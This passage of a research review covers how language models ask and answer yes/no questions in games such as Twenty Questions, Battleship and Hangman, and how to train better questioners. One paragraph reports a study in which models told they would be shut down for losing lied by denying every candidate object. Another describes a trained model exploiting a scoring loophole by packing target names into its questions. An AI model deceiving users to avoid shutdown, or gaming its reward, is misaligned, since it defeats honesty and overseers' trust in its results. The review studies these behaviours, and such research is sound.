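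For example, the prime factors of 8,051 follow from the number itself, so a perfect reasoner would have no uncertainty about them. A person who can't name them at once can ask whether 3 divides the number, then 7, then 11, and eventually find that 8,051 is 83 × 97. These checks provide no new information, but each is easier than naming the factors outright.

Language models show a similar difference between listing candidates and checking them. GPT-4o-mini listed Rosa Parks as a possible answer when the target was a man, but rejected her when BED-LLM's filter had it check her name separately. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the filter, the success rate fell by 15 to 70 percentage points in all 18 combinations of model and target set.

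The filter works because the model learned the answers to questions such as "Is Rosa Parks male?" in training. It couldn't learn there whether the person the user has in mind is male, and in BED-LLM an answerer that knew the target supplied that answer. The experiment therefore supports the claim that checking candidates can recover knowledge that listing them misses, but it doesn't show that a model could find the target without outside answers.

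Filbry and colleagues' results with fictional proteins also support the reply, because one model reached the correct probability from the same evidence when it wrote out its reasoning.

A more direct test would use factual questions that a model usually gets wrong on the first try. In one group of trials, the model would ask and answer its own yes/no questions. In another, it would reason freely for the same length of text, to help show whether extra computation alone explains any improvement. The test should also count right answers that became wrong, because a false belief can produce a series of consistent false answers.

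Self-questioning can therefore help with a half-remembered film or a logic puzzle, where the prompt and the model's training together contain the answer. It can't reveal a patient's temperature, the animal a user has secretly chosen or an event that happened after training.

### Checking answerers that know the target

A model that knows the target can give informative answers, and their value depends on how often they are right. Huang and colleagues checked the answerers in MT-InfoSeek by repeating questions, comparing models and asking people. In Twenty Questions, the answerer could say yes, no or pass. In the medical problems, it had to decide which item in the patient's record a question was about, and could reply "Not sure" if none matched.

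| Check | Twenty Questions | Medical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question to the same model | All three replies agreed for 92% to 96% of questions | Replies agreed 94% to 98% of the time |
| Putting the question to another model | 93% to 94% agreement | 94% agreement |
| Having a person judge | 91% to 96% agreement | 88% correct, 5% borderline, 7% clearly wrong |

Most disagreements in Twenty Questions were about whether a question had a clear answer. Qwen3-30B answered no when asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and the human annotator passed. When asked the same question about a T-Rex, Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini answered no, presumably because it is extinct, while GPT-5.4 and the annotator answered yes.

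These figures look worse than the 0.1% error rate that Huang and colleagues found in their audit of GPT-5-mini, but the audit left out the borderline questions, which cause most of the disagreement. It covered only 1,669 turns for which two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had both given the same definite yes or no. The audit is good evidence that GPT-5-mini rarely gets a plain fact wrong, but the comparison with a person is a better guide to how often a user would have answered differently. One annotator labelled all 300 questions in that comparison, and another person might have judged the borderline ones differently.

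The medical errors were more serious. When a model asked what type of hair loss a patient had, the answerer treated it as a question about whether the hair loss had lasted less than a year, so the reply was true of the patient but didn't answer the question. GPT-5-mini, the answerer in the main medical tests, gave the same reply to a repeated question more than 97% of the time, so repeating questions would have missed many of these mistakes.

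Truthful answerers can still differ in how much they help. For MT-InfoSeek's logic and gene problems, ordinary programs answered the questions using a cooperative, random or adversarial policy. Under the adversarial policy, the program answered truthfully but disclosed no more than necessary. Four models solving the gene problems obtained enough information most often with the cooperative answerer. How often they obtained enough fell by 25 to 42 percentage points with both the cooperative and the random answerer as the number of missing facts rose from one to four, so the main finding didn't depend on an unhelpful answerer.

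### Collaborative Battleship

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested answerers on a task with more definite facts. In their version of the board game Battleship, two players cooperate to find four ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. The Captain sees only the squares that shots have uncovered, and may ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots. The Spotter sees the whole board but may only answer yes or no.

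Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. The researchers then labelled the correct answers to the Captains' questions, dropping any question that had no yes/no answer or that the labellers disagreed on. The human Spotters answered 92.5% of the remaining 931 questions correctly.

Fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 then answered the same questions. In one condition they replied directly. In another they reasoned in writing and then wrote a short Python program that computed the answer from the board. The researchers called a question simple if its meaning was clear and the Spotter could answer it from the board alone. The rest, about 41%, were complex. Most of these referred to earlier questions or shots, as in "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", and a few were vague or ambiguous.

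The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models and for people.

| Answerer | Direct answer | Reasoning and code | Simple questions, with reasoning and code | Complex questions, with reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% | 82.8% | 90.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% | 89.7% |
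| o4-mini | 92.7% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| o3 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| People | 92.5% | – | 92.8% | 91.9% |

Reasoning and code together raised accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points across all fifteen models. The average gain is 13.9 points without Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored only 23% when answering directly because 69% of its replies broke the required format. Code helped the weaker models most, since a program counts squares reliably. GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, which already reason before they reply, gained little or nothing.

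With code, most of the models in the table did better than people on simple questions, but no model in any condition matched people on complex ones. A program can give the wrong answer if the model mistranslates the question into code. One Captain asked whether any horizontal ships were left and then, about the same ship, "is it in either row c or e?" The researchers' published program for the second question only checks whether an unfinished horizontal ship exists anywhere. Another Captain asked about row E, but the published program searches column 5.

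People also gave answers that a program wouldn't. One Spotter said the orange ship was vertical when it wasn't, which led the Captain to hit the green ship. In another game, the Captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6". The Spotter said yes because of a ship at A2, but the Captain searched near C6 and D6 and missed repeatedly. The Captain's next question began "you lied". When the players swapped roles for the next game, the former Spotter used a question to reply that nobody had lied.

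### Using the answers in Battleship

Grand and colleagues also had three models play Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter throughout. To help the Captain, they built a program that keeps a large sample of possible boards and gives more weight to those that fit the answers so far. The model proposes up to ten questions, and the program runs each one as code on the sampled boards to find how often the answer would be yes. It then picks the question with the highest expected gain. The program can also choose the shot most likely to hit, and it can look one step ahead to decide whether to ask or shoot.

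The targeting score below combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | Targeting score |
|---|---|
| Program that chooses shots and never asks a question | 0.614 |
| People | 0.615 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 |
| Llama 4 Scout alone | 0.367 |
| Llama 4 Scout, program picks the questions | 0.393 |
| Llama 4 Scout, program picks the shots | 0.685 |
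| Llama 4 Scout, program picks both | 0.741 |
| Llama 4 Scout, program also decides when to ask | 0.764 |

When Llama 4 Scout, a small Meta model, picked its own questions, it could already have worked out the answers to 18.5% of them. Letting the program pick the questions cut that share to 0.2% and nearly doubled the expected information gain per question, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits. The score hardly changed, though, because the model still chose its shots badly. The same kind of answers became far more useful once the program chose the shots.

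With the complete program, Llama 4 Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games at about 1% of the cost. Much of its advantage came from its shots, since a program that never asked anything did as well as people who asked eight questions per game. Answers account for most of the rise from 0.614 to 0.685, and better questions account for the further rise to 0.741.

The approach also worked in *Guess Who?*. When a program picked both the questions and the guesses, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 61.7% to 90%, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 30% to 72.4%.

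### Predicting another person's answer

A program that scores questions needs the answer that this particular answerer would give for each candidate, which may differ from the correct one. In one Battleship game, the Captain asked, "Is red close to green?" The Spotter said no, while all the expert labellers said yes. A program that relied on the experts' answer would have discarded the real board.

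On the 49 vague questions in the Battleship set, GPT-5 with reasoning and code matched the experts' answers 90% of the time, while the human Spotters did so 82% of the time. But a Captain playing with a person would need to know what that person means by "close", even if the experts would disagree.

Choudhury and colleagues make the same point mathematically. The best question depends on the true probabilities of the answerer's replies, which the questioner can only estimate. BED-LLM calculates its scores by first drawing candidates from its list and then predicting the reply for each. Choudhury and colleagues found that this gives a better estimate than asking the model directly what the next reply will be.

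MT-InfoSeek compares models' answers with a human annotator's, which gives a rough idea of how accurate such predictions are. Given a target and a question, GPT-5-mini disagreed with the annotator about 5% of the time, and Qwen3-30B about 8%. If each mismatch were independent and removed the target, a strict filter using Qwen3-30B's predictions would still have the target after twenty of the annotator's answers only 19% of the time.

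### When the mistakes agree

The predicted answer and the answer given differ less often when the same model produces both. Suppose the target is a platypus and the model wrongly treats all mammals as not laying eggs. For the question "Does it lay eggs?", the model predicts no for the platypus, and a copy of the model acting as answerer also says no. The filter therefore keeps the platypus, and the game can still end with the right animal. If a person truthfully answers yes instead, the filter removes the platypus.

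A test in which copies of one model play both sides can therefore overstate how well the program would do with a person. Suppose the filter's prediction for the target is wrong for 5% of questions, and the game has twenty questions:

- If the answerer makes exactly the same mistakes, the target always survives.
- If the answerer is always right, the target survives 36% of the time.
- If the answerer is also wrong 5% of the time, but independently, the two disagree on 9.5% of questions and the target survives 14% of the time.

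The disagreements that Cui and colleagues encountered show that real copies fall between these extremes. Because the team took the answers from the saved sorting instead, it could not measure how the program would perform with a person who disagrees with that sorting.

*GuessingGame* used separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B as questioner, answerer and checker. The checker classified each question and enforced the rules. Hutson and colleagues separated the roles so that the target wouldn't leak to the questioner, but separate copies can still share false beliefs. The answerer also decided when a guess was correct, so its leniency could affect the score. BED-LLM instead required final guesses to match the target's name or a listed alternative exactly.

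MT-InfoSeek gives some evidence of the effect, because it used two different models to answer the questions in Twenty Questions. When Qwen3-30B replaced GPT-5-mini as the answerer, the share of common targets that GPT-5 found fell by 14 percentage points, while the share of general objects that Qwen3-4B found rose by seven. Both did better with an answerer from their own developer. Gemini 3 Flash, whose developer made neither answerer, lost only two or three points. Qwen3-30B agreed with the human annotator slightly less often than GPT-5-mini did, which may explain part of GPT-5's drop but can't explain why Qwen3-4B improved. With 111 common targets and 200 general objects, chance could account for some of these differences. Still, we would expect this pattern if models from the same developer interpret questions in similar ways.

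For this reason, Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM with a different model as the answerer. They report that it kept its advantage over direct prompting and over choosing the most even split, so its lead doesn't depend on the questioner and the answerer being the same model. In the film task, the lead was clearest when the two models came from different families, whereas shared mistakes would have made it clearest within the same family.

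BED-LLM's lasting lead is weaker evidence about its success rate, because it could still come first if every method did worse with an unfamiliar answerer. The main tests used games between copies of one model, so a user shouldn't expect the same success rates, such as GPT-4o's 93% on animals. A second language model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. On the T-Rex question, two models from different companies gave the same answer, and the annotator disagreed with both.

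### What helps

Using a different model as the answerer costs little and can reveal results that depend on the asker and answerer making the same mistakes. Having people answer is better. If that is too expensive for every game, a person can label a few hundred questions without seeing the model's replies, as Huang and colleagues did.

Looking up or computing answers removes factual and counting errors. The logic problems in MT-InfoSeek don't need a language model to supply the answers, because a program can read each fact from the problem itself. Few everyday questions come with such a record, and even when one exists, a model may still have to match the question to the record. That step failed with the row that became a column, the hair-loss question, and the Wikipedia search that confused the cheetah with a car.

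A "cannot say" option helps an answerer that knows the target avoid forced guesses. It matters even more for a model that doesn't know the target, because "I haven't been told" is then the only honest reply, and it correctly leaves the belief unchanged. The option isn't always reliable, since 81% to 96% of the inconsistent replies in the medical problems involved a change to or from "Not sure".

Making mismatched candidates less likely, instead of ruling them out, lets the target recover from an occasional mismatch. The Battleship program assumed that 10% of answers were wrong. GPT-5's error rate was 6% overall, 2% on simple questions and 12% on complex ones. A program that set a separate rate for each kind of question could rely more on answers to the simple ones. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable each Spotter is instead of using one fixed rate.

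When Huang and colleagues replayed games to measure the quality of the questions, they multiplied a candidate's weight by 0.98 if its expected answer matched the reply, by 0.5 if the expected answer was a pass, and by 0.02 otherwise. The penalty for a mismatch involving a pass therefore depends on which side passed. If the expected answer for a Christmas tree is a pass and the answerer says no, the rule halves the tree's weight. If the expected answer is no and the answerer passes, it cuts the weight to a fiftieth, just as it would if the answerer had said yes. This second mismatch occurs when Qwen3-30B sorts the candidates and GPT-5-mini answers. Most disagreements between answerers are about when to pass, so a milder penalty in both directions would suit them better.

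## An answerer that has not chosen a target

An answerer can also give sensible replies without having a target. The physicist John Archibald Wheeler liked to describe a "surprise version" of Twenty Questions, and Scientific American's *Why Information Can't Be the Basis of Reality* relays his own account of it. The guesser leaves the room and assumes that the other players are picking something, but they pick nothing. Each player may reply yes or no freely, provided that at least one object fits that reply and all the earlier ones.

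Suppose the group plays with the eight animals from the first table and replies yes, yes and no to the three questions. Only the otter fits, so the guesser names it and the group has to agree. The guesser can't tell this game from one with a real target, but nobody had chosen the otter before the questions began. If the second reply had been no, the same questions would have led to the mouse.

The guesser's questions can also affect the result. Suppose the players toss a coin whenever both replies are still possible. The three questions from the table then lead to each animal one time in eight, but a guesser who opens with "Is it the mouse?" gets the mouse half the time. If the group had picked an animal at random beforehand, it would be the mouse one time in eight, whatever the guesser asked.

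In *Law Without Law* (1983), Wheeler called the game a "homely illustration" of an idea in quantum physics. He argued that when a photon could reach a detector by either of two routes, it is wrong to speak of the route it took before a device registers it. In *Information, Physics, Quantum* (1989), he shortened the idea to "No question, no answer".

### "Think of an object"

When a user tells a chat model to think of an object, the model usually replies that it has picked one. But the software computes each later reply from the text of the conversation, and the object isn't in that text. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, consider where else a chat service could keep the choice:

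- The model's weights are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation.
- The software saves intermediate results for the text it has already processed. These follow entirely from the text and the weights. Random sampling affects them only through the tokens it produces, so an unwritten random choice leaves no trace.
- Long-term memory features store facts about the user, who can read them.
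- Many models write out reasoning that the user doesn't see. The target could be there, but many services discard this reasoning after each reply. Some newer ones keep it.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose two secrets both fit the conversation so far, and the next question has a different correct answer for each. A model that reads only the conversation has the same probability of replying yes in both cases, so it has some chance of answering wrongly in at least one of them.

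The proof doesn't rule out a model that uses the same secret in every game. If the model always favoured 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, it could answer every question as if the number were 7 without writing it down. But a player who noticed the habit would win with the first guess.

### Testing for a fixed choice

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a simple way to see that the model has not chosen an object. The user plays as the questioner, gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They argue that this couldn't happen if the model had chosen an object at the start. They suggest thinking of all the objects that fit the answers as still possible, with each new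 answer removing some.

*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) proposes looking at the model's probabilities instead. If the model has secretly picked rock, paper or scissors and the user asks which, the probabilities for its reply should concentrate on one of the three.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a similar test on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every game, so the model's internal state was too. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. The models could reliably use a choice stated in the prompt, but the instruction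 to choose hadn't produced one.

If regenerating the reply gives a different object, the earlier conversation didn't determine the object. The model's internal calculations might still favour a few candidates or represent the whole set, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on this. Getting the same object every time wouldn't prove that the model had chosen it, because the object might be one the model tends to name anyway or the only one that fits.

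The final question also adds text that can affect the reply. This complicates the results that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which of ten items the model had selected. GPT-4o named a different item from the previous turn 23% of the time, although a second model found no contradictions in its answers. The software always used the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in the model's internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that there may have been no earlier choice to drift from, and found almost no drift when the prompt stated the choice.

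In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on up to 10. If a model picks a number and answers honestly, its rates of saying yes to the ten questions must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was 0.05 or less, because they said no to almost every question.

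A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model has made a choice, since saying yes at random one time in ten would also give a total of about 1 across ten numbers. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09 with ten numbers but 2.18 with three.

### Consistent answers without a target

In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) test whether an answerer contradicts itself. They prompt the model with a list of 80 to 100 nouns and the categories each belongs to, and tell it to pick one noun secretly. A program then asks up to twenty questions, such as "Is it a type of mammal?", and makes a final guess. The model should answer according to the list, even when the list differs from ordinary usage. If "pet" isn't among the categories for "dog", a model that has picked "dog" should answer no to "Is it a type of pet?"

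The program doesn't know which word the model picked, if any. It tracks which words still fit the replies, and the model loses if it does any of the following:

- says yes to a category that none of the remaining words belongs to
- says no to a category that all of them belong to
- says no when the program guesses the only word left
- says yes to a guess that its earlier replies have ruled out

The earlier replies already determine the answer to about a fifth of the category questions, so a wrong answer to one of these contradicts them. In 400 games each, Gemini 2.0 Pro won 95.5%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 91.2% and the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 82.5%. These figures measure consistency, not whether the model had picked a word, because a model with no word in mind could win every game by checking each reply against the list.

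Staying consistent is harder in longer games without a list. Huang, Sun and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to think of an object and asked up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A program checked the answers against 60 objects. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of the games and GPT-4o-mini in all of them, after about 41 questions on average. Many of these contradictions would not appear in a game of twenty questions.

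Contradictions appear sooner when each reply contains more information. In the number game Bulls and Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many of its digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. The reply to a typical first guess carries about three bits, while a yes/no answer carries at most one.

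Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. It claimed to have picked a number every time, but it contradicted itself in every game, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh replies. In one game, 73685 was the only number consistent with its first six replies, but when the guesser tried it, ChatGPT said that only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT named one in four of the games, and each of those numbers contradicted at least four of its replies. In the fifth game, it said it had forgotten the number.

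They also simulated a host that never picked a number but never contradicted itself. This host was more likely to give a reply the more remaining numbers it fit. In Wheeler's game, this would mean saying yes to "Is it the mouse?" one time in eight instead of tossing a coin. The guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real number, so nobody could tell from the results whether a number existed. A host that always gave the reply that left the most numbers, like the adversary described earlier, was also consistent, but the guesser needed 8.37 guesses on average against it.

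An answerer that never chose a target can still be consistent, as long as at least one candidate fits all its answers. Inconsistent answers can rule out every candidate. The lack of a target may not matter in a parlour game, but it matters more when a medical student practises diagnosis on a model that plays the patient. If the model hasn't chosen a disease, it can reject a diagnosis that fits everything it has said and accept another that fits no better.

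### Keeping the choice between turns

Baldelli and colleagues tested models in this patient role and as the host in Hangman, where the player guesses the letters of a secret word. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a different word or disease that fitted the conversation. One of these five candidates was the secret the model had revealed. The model passed if it said yes to that candidate and no to the other four. It failed if it had already given the secret away.

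They compared three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the conversation. In the second, it could also see all its earlier reasoning. In the third, it rewrote a short private note at every turn. The table shows the share of 50 games that each model passed.

| Model | Hangman, conversation only | Hangman, reasoning kept | Hangman, private note | Diagnosis, conversation only | Diagnosis, reasoning kept | Diagnosis, private note |
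|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 2% | 94% | 76% | 2% | 66% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12% | 82% | 98% | 26% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4% | 94% | 92% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12% | 98% | 100% | 14% | 82% | 56% |

Keeping the reasoning helped a lot in Hangman, but it added about ten times as much text as the note, which was usually under 100 tokens. The benefit was less consistent in diagnosis, where Qwen3-32B tended to reveal the disease to the player. Letting the models decide when to update the note usually worked less well, and Qwen3-32B then passed only 12% of its Hangman games. Four existing memory systems, which store and search past conversation, never exceeded 14% in Hangman because the secret was never part of the conversation.

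A recorded target doesn't guarantee correct answers. When Huang, Sun and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its target at every question, the share of 250-question games without a contradiction rose only from 13.5% to 21%. Also giving it the correct rankings of the objects by properties such as weight and size raised the share to 27.5%. They conclude that the main problem is the lack of a stable target, but most games still contained a contradiction when the model had both the target and the rankings.

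A model may also deny a target it has written down. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), models had to state their selected object in a separate part of every reply. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked about a different remaining object in each copy. Under neutral instructions, none of the three models denied every object. When told that losing would mean being shut down, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 27% of games and Qwen3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did.

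### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to record the target before the first question. Someone can also choose the target and give it to a separate answerer, as researchers did in most of the experiments described earlier. A program can also check each reply against a list of candidates, as the program in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* does, and reject any reply that would rule out every candidate.

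| Remedy | Is there a fixed target? | Can the answers still contradict each other? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model records a target privately | Yes, if it keeps the record unchanged | Yes, if it makes mistakes or ignores the record | The service must keep text that the user can't see |
| A separate answerer receives the target | Yes | Yes, if it makes mistakes | The answerer may reveal the target if the user asks |
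| A program checks every reply | Not necessarily | No, according to the program's list | Someone must supply the candidates and their correct answers |
| A program picks the target and works out the replies | Yes | No, if its data are consistent | The program needs data that answer every question |

If a program checks replies without recording a target, the result is Wheeler's game. The program prevents contradictions, but it can't detect a false answer that still fits another candidate. Choosing the target outside the model also allows a random choice, whereas models tend to pick the same targets repeatedly, such as the number seven.

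None of these remedies lets the user check that the target stayed the same. For Bulls and Cows, Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a program pick the number, combine it with a long random string and publish a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The program also works out every reply. At the end it reveals the number and the string, and the user recalculates the hash to check that it matches the published one. Without the random string, a player could calculate the hash of each of the 27,216 possible numbers and find the right one before the first guess.

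If a chat service has no private storage and no such program, they recommend that the model say it can't keep a secret number and offer to guess instead.

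## Training models to ask better questions

BED-LLM calculates hundreds of answer probabilities before each question in every game. Developers can instead score a model's questions during training and adjust its weights so that high-scoring questions become more likely. The trained model then writes its next question without a candidate list or any scoring. Researchers call this amortization, an accounting term for spreading a large initial cost over later use.

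Kriz and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B in 250 steps of about 47 seconds each, or a little over three hours. BED-LLM, using the same model, took about as long to play five games. The training time excludes the games that GPT-5 played beforehand to provide starting positions.

### What to reward

| Training signal | What receives a score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | A whole game | Good and bad questions in the same game get the same credit |
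| Preferring the better of two questions | A pair of questions | The pairs may not cover the questions the model asks once it has improved |
| Information gain at each turn | A single question | Someone has to supply a belief or answer probabilities |

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) scored whole games. Their method, Paprika, covers ten kinds of task, including Twenty Questions, Battleship and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each task, usually twenty times, and paired its quickest success with a random attempt that had failed or taken much longer. They then trained the model to make the success more likely relative to the other attempt. Using about 22,500 attempts in all, this training raised the average success rate by 47% of its original level.

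Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. A model trained on the other nine kinds of task improved from 42% to 62% at finding the best of several options with random payoffs, but it barely improved at Mastermind. In the forty-cities test, a Llama model with Paprika training did about as well as the ordinary version.

Paprika needs successes to learn from, so it can't teach a model much about a task the model never completes. A successful game may also contain wasted questions, which training then makes more likely. These errors tend to cancel out over many games, but needing so many games makes learning slow.

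In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) scored each question directly. Llama 2 7B saw a list of eight candidates, wrote a yes/no question and sorted the candidates by the answer each would give. It repeated this until a question split the list evenly. They collected 55,000 pairs, each with one question that split the list evenly and one that gained less than 0.8 bits of information, and trained the model to prefer the first.

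On new lists of eight everyday things, the success rate rose from 51% to 61%, and successful games took 5.2 questions instead of 7.5. On lists of eight celebrities, the success rate hardly changed, from 71% to 72%, though games became shorter. With 29 varied candidates, compared with the eight per list used in training, the success rate rose from 17% to 31%, but the average information gain fell slightly.

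Training on good questions alone worked worse than training on pairs. It shortened the games but lowered the success rate on everyday things to 42%.

### Credit for single questions

Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, combined a reward for winning with a bonus for each useful question. During training, the program knows the target. After every answer, it measures the probability b that the model gives to the target's name as the secret word. The bonus for turn t is

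0.1 × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

Suppose the target is an otter. If a question about mammals doubles the otter's probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the bonus is 0.07. If the next question leaves it at 0.02, the bonus is zero.

Every question also receives the reward of 2 for a win, minus small penalties for long games and larger ones for repeated or invalid questions. The program plays 16 games with the same target and compares the rewards turn by turn. Training makes a question more likely if its reward is above the average for that turn. The earlier method, StarPO, gives every question in a game the same credit.

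The bonus ignores any fall in the target's probability, so a game in which the probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and then rises to 0.2 collects twice as much bonus as one that goes straight from 0.1 to 0.2. In principle this could reward a detour, but allowing negative bonuses made training unstable because the changes could be very large. Training collapsed with a weight of 0.5 or more instead of 0.1.

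The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models and tested them on 433 new nouns, with twenty questions per game and no candidate list.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.0% |
| Imitating questions by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, then a reward for winning (StarPO) | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward for winning and a bonus per question | 24.8% | 33.7% |

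The last two rows support giving credit for individual questions. The researchers also report that the larger trained model beat DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters and found 14.4% of the words. That comparison is less fair because the answerer ended the game whenever a question contained the target's name, even as an example. The trained model learned to ask whether a plant was a fruit, "such as apple, banana, orange, or grape", which tested a category and four names at once. DeepSeek had no training games in which to learn this.

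The loophole doesn't account for the whole improvement. In a test on cities, the researchers rejected guesses that named more than one city, and the larger model still succeeded 12.6 percentage points more often than it did with StarPO.

### When the model scores its own questions

The bonus depends only on the probability of the actual target. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded expected information gain. Their method, ASIG, calculates it as BED-LLM does, but only during training. The model being trained lists candidates, filters them and supplies the answer probabilities.

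ASIG also rewards success within the next three questions, with 5 points for naming the target and −1 for any other question. After discounting and rescaling, naming the target immediately adds about 1.8 to the reward, three misses add −1, and a question's information gain adds between 0 and 1. A lucky guess can therefore still outscore the best possible question. For the first half of training, the researchers used only the reward for success, because the model had rarely made specific guesses.

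Qwen 2.5 models were trained on 1,000 targets in twenty categories, then tested on two categories left out of training. The table shows the share of targets the models found.

| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

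ASIG games ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM games, which makes ASIG attractive even where it found fewer targets. But most of the improvement was in the smaller model, which also began to name specific candidates earlier. A model that seldom guesses can improve simply by guessing more. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test the two rewards separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the information reward.

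### A fixed list and a separate scorer

Kriz and colleagues trained Gemma with candidates and answer probabilities that came from outside the model. The candidates were the same 200 animals throughout training, and GPT-5 estimated the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal and question. Gemma generated eight responses from each starting position, each with some reasoning followed by a question. Training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

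Write P(c) for the current probability of candidate c, P(a | c) for the probability of answer a if c is the target, and P(a) for the overall probability of that answer. The reward for a question is

r = Σ_c P(c) Σ_a P(a | c) [log P(a | c) − log P(a)]

The part in square brackets measures how much more likely an answer is for one candidate than overall. The sums average this over all answers and all candidates on the list. The result is the expected information gain, calculated with the formula that allows for unreliable answers.

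A simpler reward would use only the actual target and the answer it received:

log P(answer | target) − log P(answer)

This is a version of the realized gain from the forty-cities test. If a belief follows Bayes' rule, it equals the change in the log probability of the target. Auzina and colleagues measure that change, then remove the negative values.

Take the eight equally likely animals from the first table, with truthful answers. The gains are in bits.

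| Question | Realized gain if the target is the mouse | Realized gain if it is the otter | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the mouse? | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Is it a mammal? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the target happens to be the mouse, the realized reward for guessing it is three times the reward for the better question, so training reinforces the guess. Games with other targets correct this, because the guess gains an average of 0.54 bits over all eight animals, compared with 1 bit for the better question. The expected reward uses that average in every game. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains models to ask users for missing details, instead limits the influence of luck by capping the reward for any single question and adding the average result of several simulated continuations.

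The realized reward has a second problem if the training games don't use every candidate. Suppose all eight animals are on the list, but the target in the training games is always the mouse or the otter. "Is it a small mammal?" then always gets a yes, which doesn't distinguish between them. Its realized gain is still 2 bits, because the gain is calculated from the full list, where the probability of a yes is one in four. The expected gain over the full list is 0.81 bits. In Kriz and colleagues' experiment, only 100 of the 200 animals served as targets in training, so a similar distortion was possible.

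Gemma found 43.3% of new animals when trained with the expected reward, which removes the effect of luck, compared with 34.0% when trained with the realized reward. Its questions gained an average of 0.48 bits instead of 0.42. The expected reward was also better for plants and countries, but it was worse for celebrities, where Gemma found 17.3% instead of 23.3%.

### What the list leaves out

To measure the damage from a list that is too narrow, Kriz and colleagues trained one model with 100 varied animals and another with 100 mammals, and told both that the category was animals.

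The model trained on varied animals found 41.3% of the test animals, while the one trained only on mammals found 16.7%. The mammal-trained model did worse than the other even on mammals, and on other animals it did worse than Gemma had before training. The researchers suggest that a wider range of animals teaches more kinds of features, which also help to tell mammals apart. The experiment changed both the targets in the training games and the scoring list, so it can't show which change caused the worse results.

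Doubling the varied list to 200 made little difference for animals, but success on plants rose from 28.0% to 40.7%. Each rate comes from 150 games with a single trained model, so another training run might produce a different gap.

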